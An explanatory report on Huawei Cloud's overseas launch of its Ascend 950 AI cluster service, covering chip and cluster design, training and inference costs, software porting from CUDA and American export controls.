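# Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 computing service for customers outside China

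## What went on sale on November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, Huawei Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese technology company Huawei, began selling its AI Cluster Service (AICS) to customers outside China. The service rents customers computing clusters that run on the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 generation of artificial-intelligence chips. Customers use the chips over a network and receive no hardware. The service had been available in China since September 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

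Huawei Cloud's chief executive, Zhou Yuefeng (Peter Zhou in English), had given both dates on September 18 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. The English press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Huawei Cloud Rolls Out Enterprise AI Products Across the Board* (2026), refers only to "the latest AICS" and does not name the chip. The Chinese product name does include the chip's name. 东方财富网's *华为灵衢昇腾950智算集群服务全球上线* (2026), a short news item on a financial portal, reports that Zhou launched the "Lingqu Ascend 950 intelligent computing cluster service". Lingqu, or UnifiedBus in English, is Huawei's technology for connecting chips to one another.

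The November 30 launch gave foreign customers a new generation of chips under an existing service, AICS. Huawei Cloud had introduced AICS in June 2026 at a Shanghai conference covered in Converge Digest's *Huawei Cloud Unveils Agentic AI Infrastructure Stack*. AAP's *Huawei Cloud Launches Agentic Infrastructure and CodeArts Agent OBT in Thailand* records its presentation to Thai customers the following month. A different project that is easy to confuse with this one also opened in November. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), Huawei and several other Chinese companies set up a single cluster of Ascend 950DT chips (one of the two versions of the 950) in a city on China's southern coast to serve foreign customers, at a cost of 1 billion yuan, about $150 million.

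### Accelerators and clusters

Computationally, a neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions on stored numbers called parameters. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs thousands of these operations at once, which an ordinary processor cannot do. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, calls its accelerators GPUs, while Huawei's are called NPUs. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019.

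An accelerator's performance depends mostly on its logic silicon, which does the arithmetic, and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the logic silicon that supply it with data. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, manufacturers cannot make a single piece of logic silicon much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so they place several pieces in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large pieces with eight stacks of HBM.

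Large models need more memory and arithmetic than one accelerator can supply, so operators join accelerators into clusters. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, compares Huawei's "supernodes" to racks that hold many chips, and a cluster to a group of such racks. The Ascend 950 system that Huawei described in September has 1,024 accelerator cards. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), it can deliver up to 1 exaflops, or 10^18 operations a second, on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format).

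That figure is an upper limit. The roadmap in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives each Ascend 950 a peak of 1 petaflops (10^15 operations a second) in the same format, and 1,024 times that is almost exactly the figure for the whole cluster. Huawei's number is therefore the sum of the chips' individual peaks. It doesn't account for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other, which is a large share of their time in real work.

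### Training, inference and tokens

Customers rent accelerators for training and inference. To train a model, the cluster runs through a huge body of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters a little each time. Inference uses the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a request. In both cases, a language model handles text as tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than a word in English. Sellers usually bill for a model's use by the token.

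These needs lead to different purchases. Suppose an insurer in Bangkok wants a language model to read claims written in Thai, and chooses one with 70 billion parameters.

If the insurer trains the model from nothing, it might use 2 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

The 1,024-card cluster would need about 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days, if it ran at 30% of its peak, which is a reasonable guess for a well-run job. The insurer has to rent the whole cluster for that month. The chips have to work in step because each holds one part of the same calculation, so a single failed card can stop all the others. This is why Huawei Cloud advertises long stable runs and quick recovery from faults. At the end, the insurer has a file of parameters that it can run elsewhere.

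Most insurers would instead take a published model and train it a little further on their own documents. Training on 2 billion tokens of old claims would need a thousandth of the computation, taking about 47 minutes on the same cluster or a few days on a small part of it. Huawei Cloud has a separate platform for this kind of adaptation, ModelArts, which offers customers guidance on data ratios and training settings, according to Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries*.

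Serving the model would take a handful of accelerators for years, whereas training it took a thousand for a month. If 20,000 claims arrive each day, and the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 for each, it processes 70 million tokens a day. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a day's claims require about 10^19 operations, which the full cluster could finish in ten seconds at its peak. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 70 gigabytes. It would fit on one Ascend 950, which has either 128 or 144 gigabytes of memory, depending on the version, according to the roadmap that Forrester reproduces. The insurer would want several chips, because claims bunch up in office hours and a chip runs far below its peak while it writes text, as it has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token. The insurer would also pay for these chips overnight,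 when fewer claims arrive.

The insurer can also pay per token instead of renting chips. Another company runs a suitable model on its own accelerators, and the insurer sends it each claim, gets back the answer and pays for the tokens used. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the insurer would pay $70 on a working day and nothing on a holiday. The seller bears the cost of idle chips and spreads it over many customers, but the insurer has to choose from the seller's list of models, and the seller decides which hardware runs them and when to retire a version.

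AICS is for the insurer that rents chips to train or serve models. Huawei Cloud also sells Model-as-a-Service, in which developers call models from several companies with "no deployment required", according to LiveNews.co.nz. Zhou's predecessor, Zhang Ping'an, argued for this second service in a September 2025 speech summarised by AI Magazine (2025). He said that enterprises want the results of AI computing without having to manage infrastructure, and that a token service hides that infrastructure from them. He is probably right about the Bangkok insurer. The natural customers for a cluster are a much smaller group than all AI users. They are companies that develop models, companies that resell access to them, and institutions that want to run a model of their own choosing at scale.

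### Renting a cluster and buying one

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the machines in them, so the customer avoids the high purchase price of AI hardware. An earlier Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C chips costs $8.2 million, according to the reference page *Ascend 910*. At the same price per chip, 1,024 accelerators would cost about $22 million. This figure gives only the order of magnitude, because the Ascend 950 is a different chip and may well cost more. It also excludes the building, cooling and power supply, which are major expenses at the scale on which providers operate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, represents $6.4 billion of capital.

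Renting spreads such sums over small payments. In August 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese rival, began renting out its own supernode by the hour, though only to domestic users, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*. Zhou makes the broader argument in China Daily's *Huawei Cloud champions public cloud as key to AI* (2026), which quotes him on the "intensive construction advantages" of public cloud. He seems to mean that a few large shared facilities use their equipment better than many small private ones. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for anyone whose demand goes up and down, as the insurer's does when it drops at night.

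Renters also avoid some of the risk of owning outdated hardware. Huawei said in September that the Ascend 960DT, the first version of the next generation, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, TechNode reported. A company that bought Ascend 950 clusters at the end of November 2026 could see a successor within four months.

Customers who buy their machines have control over them, because nobody can raise the rent or switch the machines off remotely when the law changes. Chips that Huawei sells abroad have to cross a border, while those that Huawei Cloud rents to foreign customers can either stay in China, with only data travelling, or sit in a data centre in the customer's own country. Neither the September press release nor TechNode's report of the launch states where the Ascend 950 chips for overseas customers are. Their location affects how quickly the service responds, which country's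 courts can reach the customer's data, and which export rules apply.

### Huawei, its cloud business and American export rules

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment. It was once China's largest domestic smartphone maker, before it became caught up in the technology dispute between Washington and Beijing (Fortune, 2024). It designs its own AI chips, builds servers and networks around them, and rents them out through its cloud, so AICS customers depend on one company for nearly every layer of the system.

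The cloud business, legally named Huawei Cloud Computing Technologies, had 101 availability zones in 34 regions in March 2026, according to Kyodo News PR Wire's *Huawei Cloud Summit at MWC26*. A region is a geographical area the provider serves, and an availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. In the second half of 2026 the company promoted its AI products in Thailand, Nigeria, Europe and Brazil, according to Huawei Cloud's *Press Releases*. It therefore already has a sales organisation and data centres abroad. But most cloud regions mainly provide ordinary computing and storage, so the count of 34 does not show how many contain Ascend 950 chips.

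An export control is a government rule requiring a licence before particular goods, software or technology may leave the country or reach particular users. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that nobody may supply with items subject to American export rules without a licence from the department. Huawei has been on it since May 2019. American rules extend to many products that foreign factories make with American technology, so the listing and later restrictions cut Huawei off from much more than American suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the original Ascend 910 in 2019, according to the *Ascend 910* page. By September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, was describing a strategy of joining many chips together that relied on the manufacturing processes available in China, CGTN reported.

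The Entity List restricts what others may supply to Huawei, but does not in itself forbid a company in Bangkok or São Paulo from buying from Huawei. In a May 2025 notice, however, the US government warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world may breach American export rules.

A foreign company considering the service needs to know how fast the clusters run real models, how often they fail, and how much work it takes to move software onto them from Nvidia's chips. It also needs to know how much capacity Huawei can offer, since Huawei can rent abroad only the chips that its manufacturers manage to produce and its Chinese customers do not take. And it needs to know who can use the service legally under American and Chinese rules, and who can use it in practice, given where the chips are and what a customer's own banks, investors and suppliers will accept.

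## Ascend systems before the 950 and the models run on them

Most public evidence of how Ascend clusters perform in real work is about an older chip, the Ascend 910C, and a system that joins 384 of them. American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply shaped the design of both.

### From the 310 to the 910C

Huawei relies on other companies, called foundries, to manufacture its chips. The Ascend 310 of 2018 was a small chip for running models in cameras and similar devices. The Ascend 910 of 2019 was a large chip for training models, and TSMC made it with a 7-nanometre process. Process names refer loosely to the size of the features on a chip. Smaller features fit more circuits into the same area and use less power per operation.

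The Entity List ban at first let TSMC keep making Huawei's own designs in Taiwan. In 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its rules to foundries that use American equipment, which all advanced foundries do, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, also has a 7-nanometre process and can make the two successor chips, the 910B and the 910C. But TSMC made the silicon in most of them, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They write that Huawei got round the sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. They put the total from TSMC at 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. That would be enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two, across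 2024 and 2025.

The 910C's memory was foreign too. Patel and colleagues estimate that before the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks, mainly from Samsung, which is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. More arrived after the ban, they report, because it covered bare memory stacks but not finished packages. A distributor's partners attached the stacks to a cheap logic chip with what the analysts believe was deliberately weak solder, and Chinese companies could then remove the stacks. If this one firm's estimates are even roughly right, the 910C was made largely from foreign parts, and its record is weak evidence about chips that Huawei has to build from Chinese silicon and memory.

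Each of the 910C's two dies has 24 cores for multiplying matrices and 48 for simpler operations on rows of numbers. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with these chips, reports that the package has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second. Patel and colleagues rate the 910C at a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell.

Huawei's strategy is therefore to join many chips together. Xu (2025) argued in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". Chips that share a calculation must keep exchanging intermediate results, so if the links between them are slow, extra chips mostly add waiting time. Huawei had spent three decades making network equipment, so the links were the part of the problem it was best placed to solve.

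### How CloudMatrix384 joins its chips

In March 2025 Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a machine with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. CloudMatrix384 is the version that Huawei Cloud rents out. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description. Engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs models for customers, wrote the paper.

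The basic unit is a server with eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold 48 of these servers, for a total of 384 accelerators. Four more racks hold a second layer of switches, in seven groups of 16. Each of a server's seven switch chips links to all 16 switches in a different group, and each of those switches has 48 ports, one for every server. Data can therefore pass between any two accelerators through at most three switches, and the links leaving a server can carry as much traffic as the links inside it.

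In most clusters, connections between servers are much slower than those within a server, so engineers try to keep closely related work inside a single server. Zuo and colleagues report that in CloudMatrix384, bandwidth falls by less than 3% and delay grows by less than a microsecond when data leaves the server. Two slower networks carry the rest of the traffic, one to other supernodes and the other to storage and the data centre.

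The links also let the chips share memory. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, known as the key-value cache, so it does not have to process the whole text again for each word it writes. CloudMatrix384 combines the ordinary memory attached to its Kunpeng processors into one pool, which every accelerator can read at about the same speed. If two employees of the Bangkok insurer ask about the same long policy document, the second request can reuse the cache from the first, whereas in an ordinary cluster it may go to a server that does not hold that cache. The pool can also hold the models. In a test of switching between models, the pooled system took about 5 seconds on average, compared with about 281 seconds for a system with separate memories.

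CloudMatrix384 uses far more electricity than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. According to Patel and colleagues, it has more than five times as many chips, each about a third as fast, and its peak of 300 petaflops on 16-bit numbers is almost double the Nvidia rack's. Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, reports that it draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia rack, and calculates that the Nvidia rack does 2.3 times as much work for the same power. Some of CloudMatrix384's power goes to its network, which needs 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia designed a comparable optical system for 256 chips in 2022 but dropped it as too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

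CloudMatrix384's higher power use adds less to its cost than it might seem. Running the $8.2 million machine at 559 kilowatts all year takes 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, or about $390,000 at an illustrative 8 cents each. Patel and colleagues argue that China has ample electricity but is short of chips, which makes the trade-off sensible there. It is less obviously sensible abroad, because a data centre with a fixed grid connection would get less than half as much computing from the same power with CloudMatrix384 as with Nvidia's rack.

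### What Huawei measured in 2025

Zuo and colleagues tested the machine with DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its parameters are in groups called experts, and at each layer the model sends a token to 8 of 256 experts. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces computation but requires chips to exchange more data, because the chosen experts are usually on different chips. It therefore runs well on a machine with fast links between all its chips.

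The test used 256 of the 384 chips. Ninety-six handled prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt. The other 160 handled decoding, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. Each of the 320 dies in the decoding chips held one expert.

Decoding speed depends on how long each user will wait for the next token. A chip works most efficiently when it writes for many users at once, since it can fetch a parameter from memory and use it for all of them. But each extra user slows down the others. The engineers set three limits on the time per token, with prompts of 4,096 tokens:

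| Limit on time per token | Requests handled at once per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 96 | 1,943 | about 20 |
| 30 milliseconds | 24 | 974 | about 41 |
| 15 milliseconds | 8 | 538 | about 67 |

Under the tightest limit, each user gets text more than three times as fast, but the chip's total output falls by 72%. A provider billing by the token would have to charge much more for the faster service. Output also depends on prompt length. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the chip could handle 128 requests at once and produced 2,733 tokens a second within the 50-millisecond limit.

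The paper's abstract gives a projected prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second per chip, which assumes that the work divides perfectly evenly among the experts. The measured speed was 5,655. During decoding, the model saves time by guessing one token ahead and then checking the guess. For the decoding results, the engineers assumed that 70% of these guesses would be right.

Zuo and colleagues compare these results with published ones for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The H100 was about a tenth faster at both stages, with 6,288 tokens a second for prefill and 2,172 for decoding, though its decoding test ran more requests at once and had a slightly looser time limit. Huawei's engineers prefer to divide speed by each chip's theoretical peak, and the 910C scores higher on that measure, at 1.29 tokens a second per trillion operations against 1.10. The higher ratio reflects well on Huawei's software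 and network, but it does not matter to customers, who pay for tokens or for hours of chip time.

To reach these speeds, the engineers converted most of the model's arithmetic to 8-bit integers, which can make a model's answers worse. They compared the converted model with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks and found that scores differed by at most about two percentage points, some higher and some lower.

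The results are solid evidence that 910Cs could serve a leading model of early 2025 at a competitive speed when the people who built the machine also tuned the software. They are now out of date, because they come from June 2025 and involve a different chip from the 950 and a model that DeepSeek has since replaced. In September 2025, Huawei Cloud said that the average inference performance of a CloudMatrix384 card was three to four times that of Nvidia's H20. That comparison is harder to draw conclusions from, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened the H20 to satisfy American export rules for China.

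Huawei Cloud's AI computing service grew from 321 customers in 2024 to 1,805 by September 2025. The company didn't break these figures down by country or by amount of computing, so a firm using thousands of chips counts the same as one running a small trial. The later figure was also 14 months old when the Ascend 950 service opened abroad. Far fewer customers bought whole machines. Xu said, also in September 2025, that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip SuperPoDs, which hold about 115,000 chips in total, for just over 20 customers.

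### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that breaks a model into operators, which are standard steps such as multiplying two matrices. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries out the step on a particular kind of chip. Nvidia has offered CUDA, its software for writing and running kernels, since 2007, and researchers usually publish new techniques with CUDA kernels first.

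CANN is Huawei's counterpart. It consists of a driver, a runtime that schedules work and manages memory, and libraries of ready-made kernels. A compiler called the graph engine looks at the whole sequence of operators and merges steps where it can. Zuo and colleagues and a later field study by Zheng Yu, discussed below, describe the main substitutions:

| Task | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
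|---|---|---|
| Running PyTorch models | built-in CUDA support | the torch_npu adapter |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL library | HCCL library |
| Replaying a recorded series of operations | CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
| Serving language models to many users | vLLM | vLLM with the vLLM-Ascend plugin |
| Writing new kernels | CUDA, Triton | Ascend C |

The first change can be as small as adding one import. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, uses an import at the start of its programs to redirect PyTorch's calls from CUDA to the Ascend software, which avoids rewriting each reference to CUDA in the code.

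Missing kernels take more work. One part of the same model depended on FlashAttention, a widely used package of fast kernels for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. The package did not exist for Ascend, so the developers rebuilt that part with Huawei's kernels. They also had to replace a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. *PanguMotion* (2026) describes a model that predicts how vehicles will move. The original version used a form of attention that compares each item only with its neighbours and needs a GPU. Its developers replaced this with ordinary attention, which compares every item with every other, and report that the new version ran about as fast. Such a substitution changes the model itself, so the developer has to test its accuracy again.

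The communication library is easy to replace because most programs call it through PyTorch. Deciding how to redivide the model across chips is harder. A division that works well on servers of eight Nvidia chips may work poorly, or not at all, on a machine with 384 closely linked Ascends.

Zuo and colleagues call the whole process "almost friction-free", but the most detailed independent account from 2026 differs sharply. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes deploying two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 accelerators. One version graded the answers of twenty other language models, and the other handled images as well as text.

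Yu had to apply twelve patches to the vLLM-Ascend plugin before the models worked. Several of the faults appeared only when he split the image model into two successive stages on separate groups of chips. He had to split it because the plugin could divide a layer among at most eight chips and the model needed all 16. The plugin's usual test case for this family of models ran in one stage, so nobody had tested the code for two. The worst fault corrupted the model's output without producing an error message. At the boundary between the stages, the software merged several parallel streams of intermediate values into one and then copied it back out. A customer who checked only that the service had started would have missed this. Yu recommends comparing results layer by layer with a trusted version of the model on other hardware.

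The service also crashed sometimes under sustained load, when kernels tried to read memory addresses that did not exist, so Yu ran a separate program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. He switched off several features meant to speed up the models because they caused errors or instability. The grading service's total output peaked at about four streams of requests, and at six the queue grew and output fell. Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image model's benchmark scores matched or exceeded those of the reference version. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that engineering time adds more to the cost of using it than buying the chips does.

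Yu tested one machine and one series of the plugin, and he chose models that strain the software. He says simpler models would run into fewer problems and later releases will probably fix some of them. So both accounts may be accurate, but for different customers. A company with a conventional model, in a configuration that Huawei has tested, may find the move easy. A company that wants to run the newest mixture-of-experts model with images and long documents will probably have an experience closer to Yu's, and is also more likely to need a cluster.

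Huawei has tried to reduce these costs by opening its software. In 2025, Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code, along with the interfaces to the compiler, by the end of that year. In September 2026, the company released the code for all the main training stages of its own openPangu-2.0 model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). This code gives developers a working example to copy. Huawei says it wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported the same month. The Ascend 950 also adds a more GPU-like programming style, which should make new kernels easier to write but may require developers to retune kernels tuned for the 910C.

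### Models trained on Ascend

Training is more demanding on a cluster than inference. If a chip fails while serving a model, the operator can send its requests elsewhere, but the same fault can halt a whole training run. Training also requires a second set of kernels to compute how each parameter should change, and small numerical errors can build up over many steps until the model is useless.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team, provides the most informative early result. It describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team reports 30.0% utilisation, meaning that 30% of the chips' theoretical peak went into arithmetic the model needed. Developers using Nvidia chips commonly report 35% to 45%, though mostly for models without experts, which are easier to run efficiently. The 32-day estimate for the Bangkok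 insurer's training run assumes the same 30%.

The team started from 18.9% on 4,000 chips. It raised the figure by letting chips calculate while data was travelling, moving some intermediate results to the host processors' memory, and shifting experts between chips when their workloads were uneven. Total speed rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, about 60% more per chip. At that speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days.

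The team also designed the model around the chip. It simulated about 10,000 combinations of layer count, width and other dimensions and chose the one with the highest predicted speed on Ascend hardware. The simulator predicted 15.49 seconds for a training step that took 17.20. A customer who brings an existing model can't choose its dimensions, so the 30% figure is better read as what Huawei's specialists achieved under favourable conditions than as typical.

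The best-known failure became public three months later, in August 2025, when the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips after encouragement from Chinese officials. The company could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) attributes the account to three unnamed sources. The account is weaker evidence than a technical paper, and it gives no chip count or description of the faults. But companies seldom write papers about failed training runs, so published results are bound to look better than the full record.

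In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing company on a US blacklist, said it had trained an image model on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers. It was the first major Chinese AI company other than Huawei to publicise such a result, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). By June a growing number of laboratories were trying to move the earlier phases of training to Chinese chips, according to Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026).

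Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, usually takes most of the computation. Post-training then adjusts the resulting model to follow instructions or reason better. According to the Shenzhen city government, a group that included Huawei completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in June on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware reported the claim in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, citing the South China Morning Post. Adjusting every parameter of so large a model is a serious test of the software, but it does not show that the same chips could have pretrained the model. Feng (2026) judged in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

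The strongest evidence from a developer other than Huawei appeared in November 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's laboratory, describes how the state-owned carrier pretrained a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. China Telecom used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, so the project shows little about how PyTorch users would fare at this scale. Outsiders can test the result because the company has since released the model's parameters, as Faisal (2026) reported in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*.

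The laboratory's account also shows where the time goes in a large run. A common way to divide a model is to give each group of chips a few successive layers, like stations on an assembly line. The later stations stand idle until the first pieces of work reach them, and the early ones stand idle at the end. With *p* stations and *m* pieces of work, the idle share is

(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

With four stations and eight pieces, the idle share is 3/11, or 27%. China Telecom's engineers removed the assembly line. Instead, each chip stores a slice of the parameters and collects the rest of a layer from other chips just before it needs them. This causes constant traffic, so the engineers kept it inside each SuperPoD, where the links are fast. They sent only the combined corrections to the parameters over the slower links between SuperPoDs.

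On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, with texts of 262,144 tokens, the new layout cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Removing duplicated work in parameter updates brought it down to 28.9 seconds. Two further changes, each tested separately from that point, reduced it to 26.9 and 24.5 seconds. The engineers measured all these times on real chips. Some of the paper's larger gains, including a 4.68-fold increase in the speed of reading long prompts, come from a Huawei simulator, and the engineers warn that its results may be optimistic.

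Like Huawei's team, China Telecom designed its model to suit the hardware. The 910C multiplies matrices well but is relatively weak at other operations and at fetching data from memory. The engineers therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones. This gave the chips larger multiplications and fewer interruptions, and training ran about 10% faster.

In an even larger project, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Several Chinese companies besides Huawei make such chips, so without the maker's name, it is unclear whether Meituan used Ascend.

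DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again, training its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays this from a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited unnamed industry sources. A finished V5 would be stronger evidence that Ascend chips can train large models than any of the earlier projects, because DeepSeek doesn't sell the chips and went back to Nvidia when its last attempt to train on them failed.

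## The Ascend 950 chip and how thousands of them are joined

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions built on the same silicon, the 950PR and the 950DT. Xu announced both in September 2025, along with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine that would join 8,192 of the 950DTs. Huawei has kept to his dates, but the products it now lists fall short of several of his specifications. The largest SuperPoD on its product page has 1,024 chips.

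### The roadmap and the products

Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026. Huawei launched it on March 20, on a plug-in card called the Atlas 350, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter. Huawei first showed a physical SuperPoD in public on July 17, at an AI conference in Shanghai, as 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) reports. By mid-September, Huawei was saying that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

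On the roadmap, both versions run at 1 petaflops in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Shorter numbers are faster to multiply and move, but less precise. The versions differ in memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of a cheaper kind that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of a faster kind, HiZQ 2.0, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

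The table compares the roadmap with the products and with three Nvidia chips: the H200 (2024), the B300 (in volume production in 2026) and Rubin (Nvidia's newest). Speeds are theoretical peaks, and link speeds count traffic in both directions.

| Chip | FP8, petaflops | FP4, petaflops | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Links, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, roadmap | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 2 |
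| 950PR on the Atlas 350 card | 0.80 | 1.56 | 112 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 950DT, roadmap | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | 2 |
| 950DT in the SuperPoD | 0.92 | 1.78 | 96 | 4 | 1.68 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | no FP4 circuits | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 3.6 |

The products are slower than the roadmap because Huawei sells the chip in several grades. A complete Ascend 950 has 36 cores for multiplying matrices. The chips on the Atlas 350 have 28 working cores, and the speeds Huawei lists for the SuperPoD match a grade with 32. Chipmakers often switch off faulty cores so they can sell chips they would otherwise throw away. The top grade of the 950DT reaches Xu's figures, but Huawei lists the SuperPoD's chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, a third less than he promised.

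A 950DT that met its roadmap specifications would do FP8 arithmetic half as fast as an H200 and have somewhat less memory bandwidth. Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind on individual chips, because the H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The B300 does FP4 arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT. The 950's best feature is its links, which on the roadmap are more than twice as fast as the H200's and slightly faster than the B300's. The links in the SuperPoD are slower than the roadmap's but still nearly twice as fast as the H200's.

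Although it is newer, the 950DT has a peak speed on 16-bit numbers about 40% lower than that of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. The 384-chip machine of 2025 peaks at 300 petaflops, or 0.78 for each 910C, while a SuperPoD cabinet of 64 chips peaks at 31.1, or 0.49 for each 950DT. According to Epoch AI, the 950 has two pieces of silicon of roughly 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei shrank them because small pieces are less likely to contain a defect. However, the 950 handles FP8 and FP4, which the 910C does not, and its links are 2.5 times as fast. It can also fetch data from memory in units of 128 bytes, down from 512, which wastes less bandwidth when a program needs small scattered items.

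Most of the improvement Xu advertised for the full SuperPoD also comes from the number of chips. He expected it to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip machine, but with 21 times as many chips, so each would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. For inference, he projected a 26.5-fold gain with the help of FP4, or about 24% more per chip.

When Huawei launched the 950PR, it claimed 2.87 times the performance of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Huawei gave this figure alongside the card's FP4 speed of 1.56 petaflops, but the H20 has no FP4 circuits. The ratio probably comes from the two products' 16-bit speeds, 425 and 148 trillion operations a second, which it matches. The H20 has nearly three times the Huawei card's memory bandwidth, so it would generate answers faster.

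### Why one version reads and the other writes

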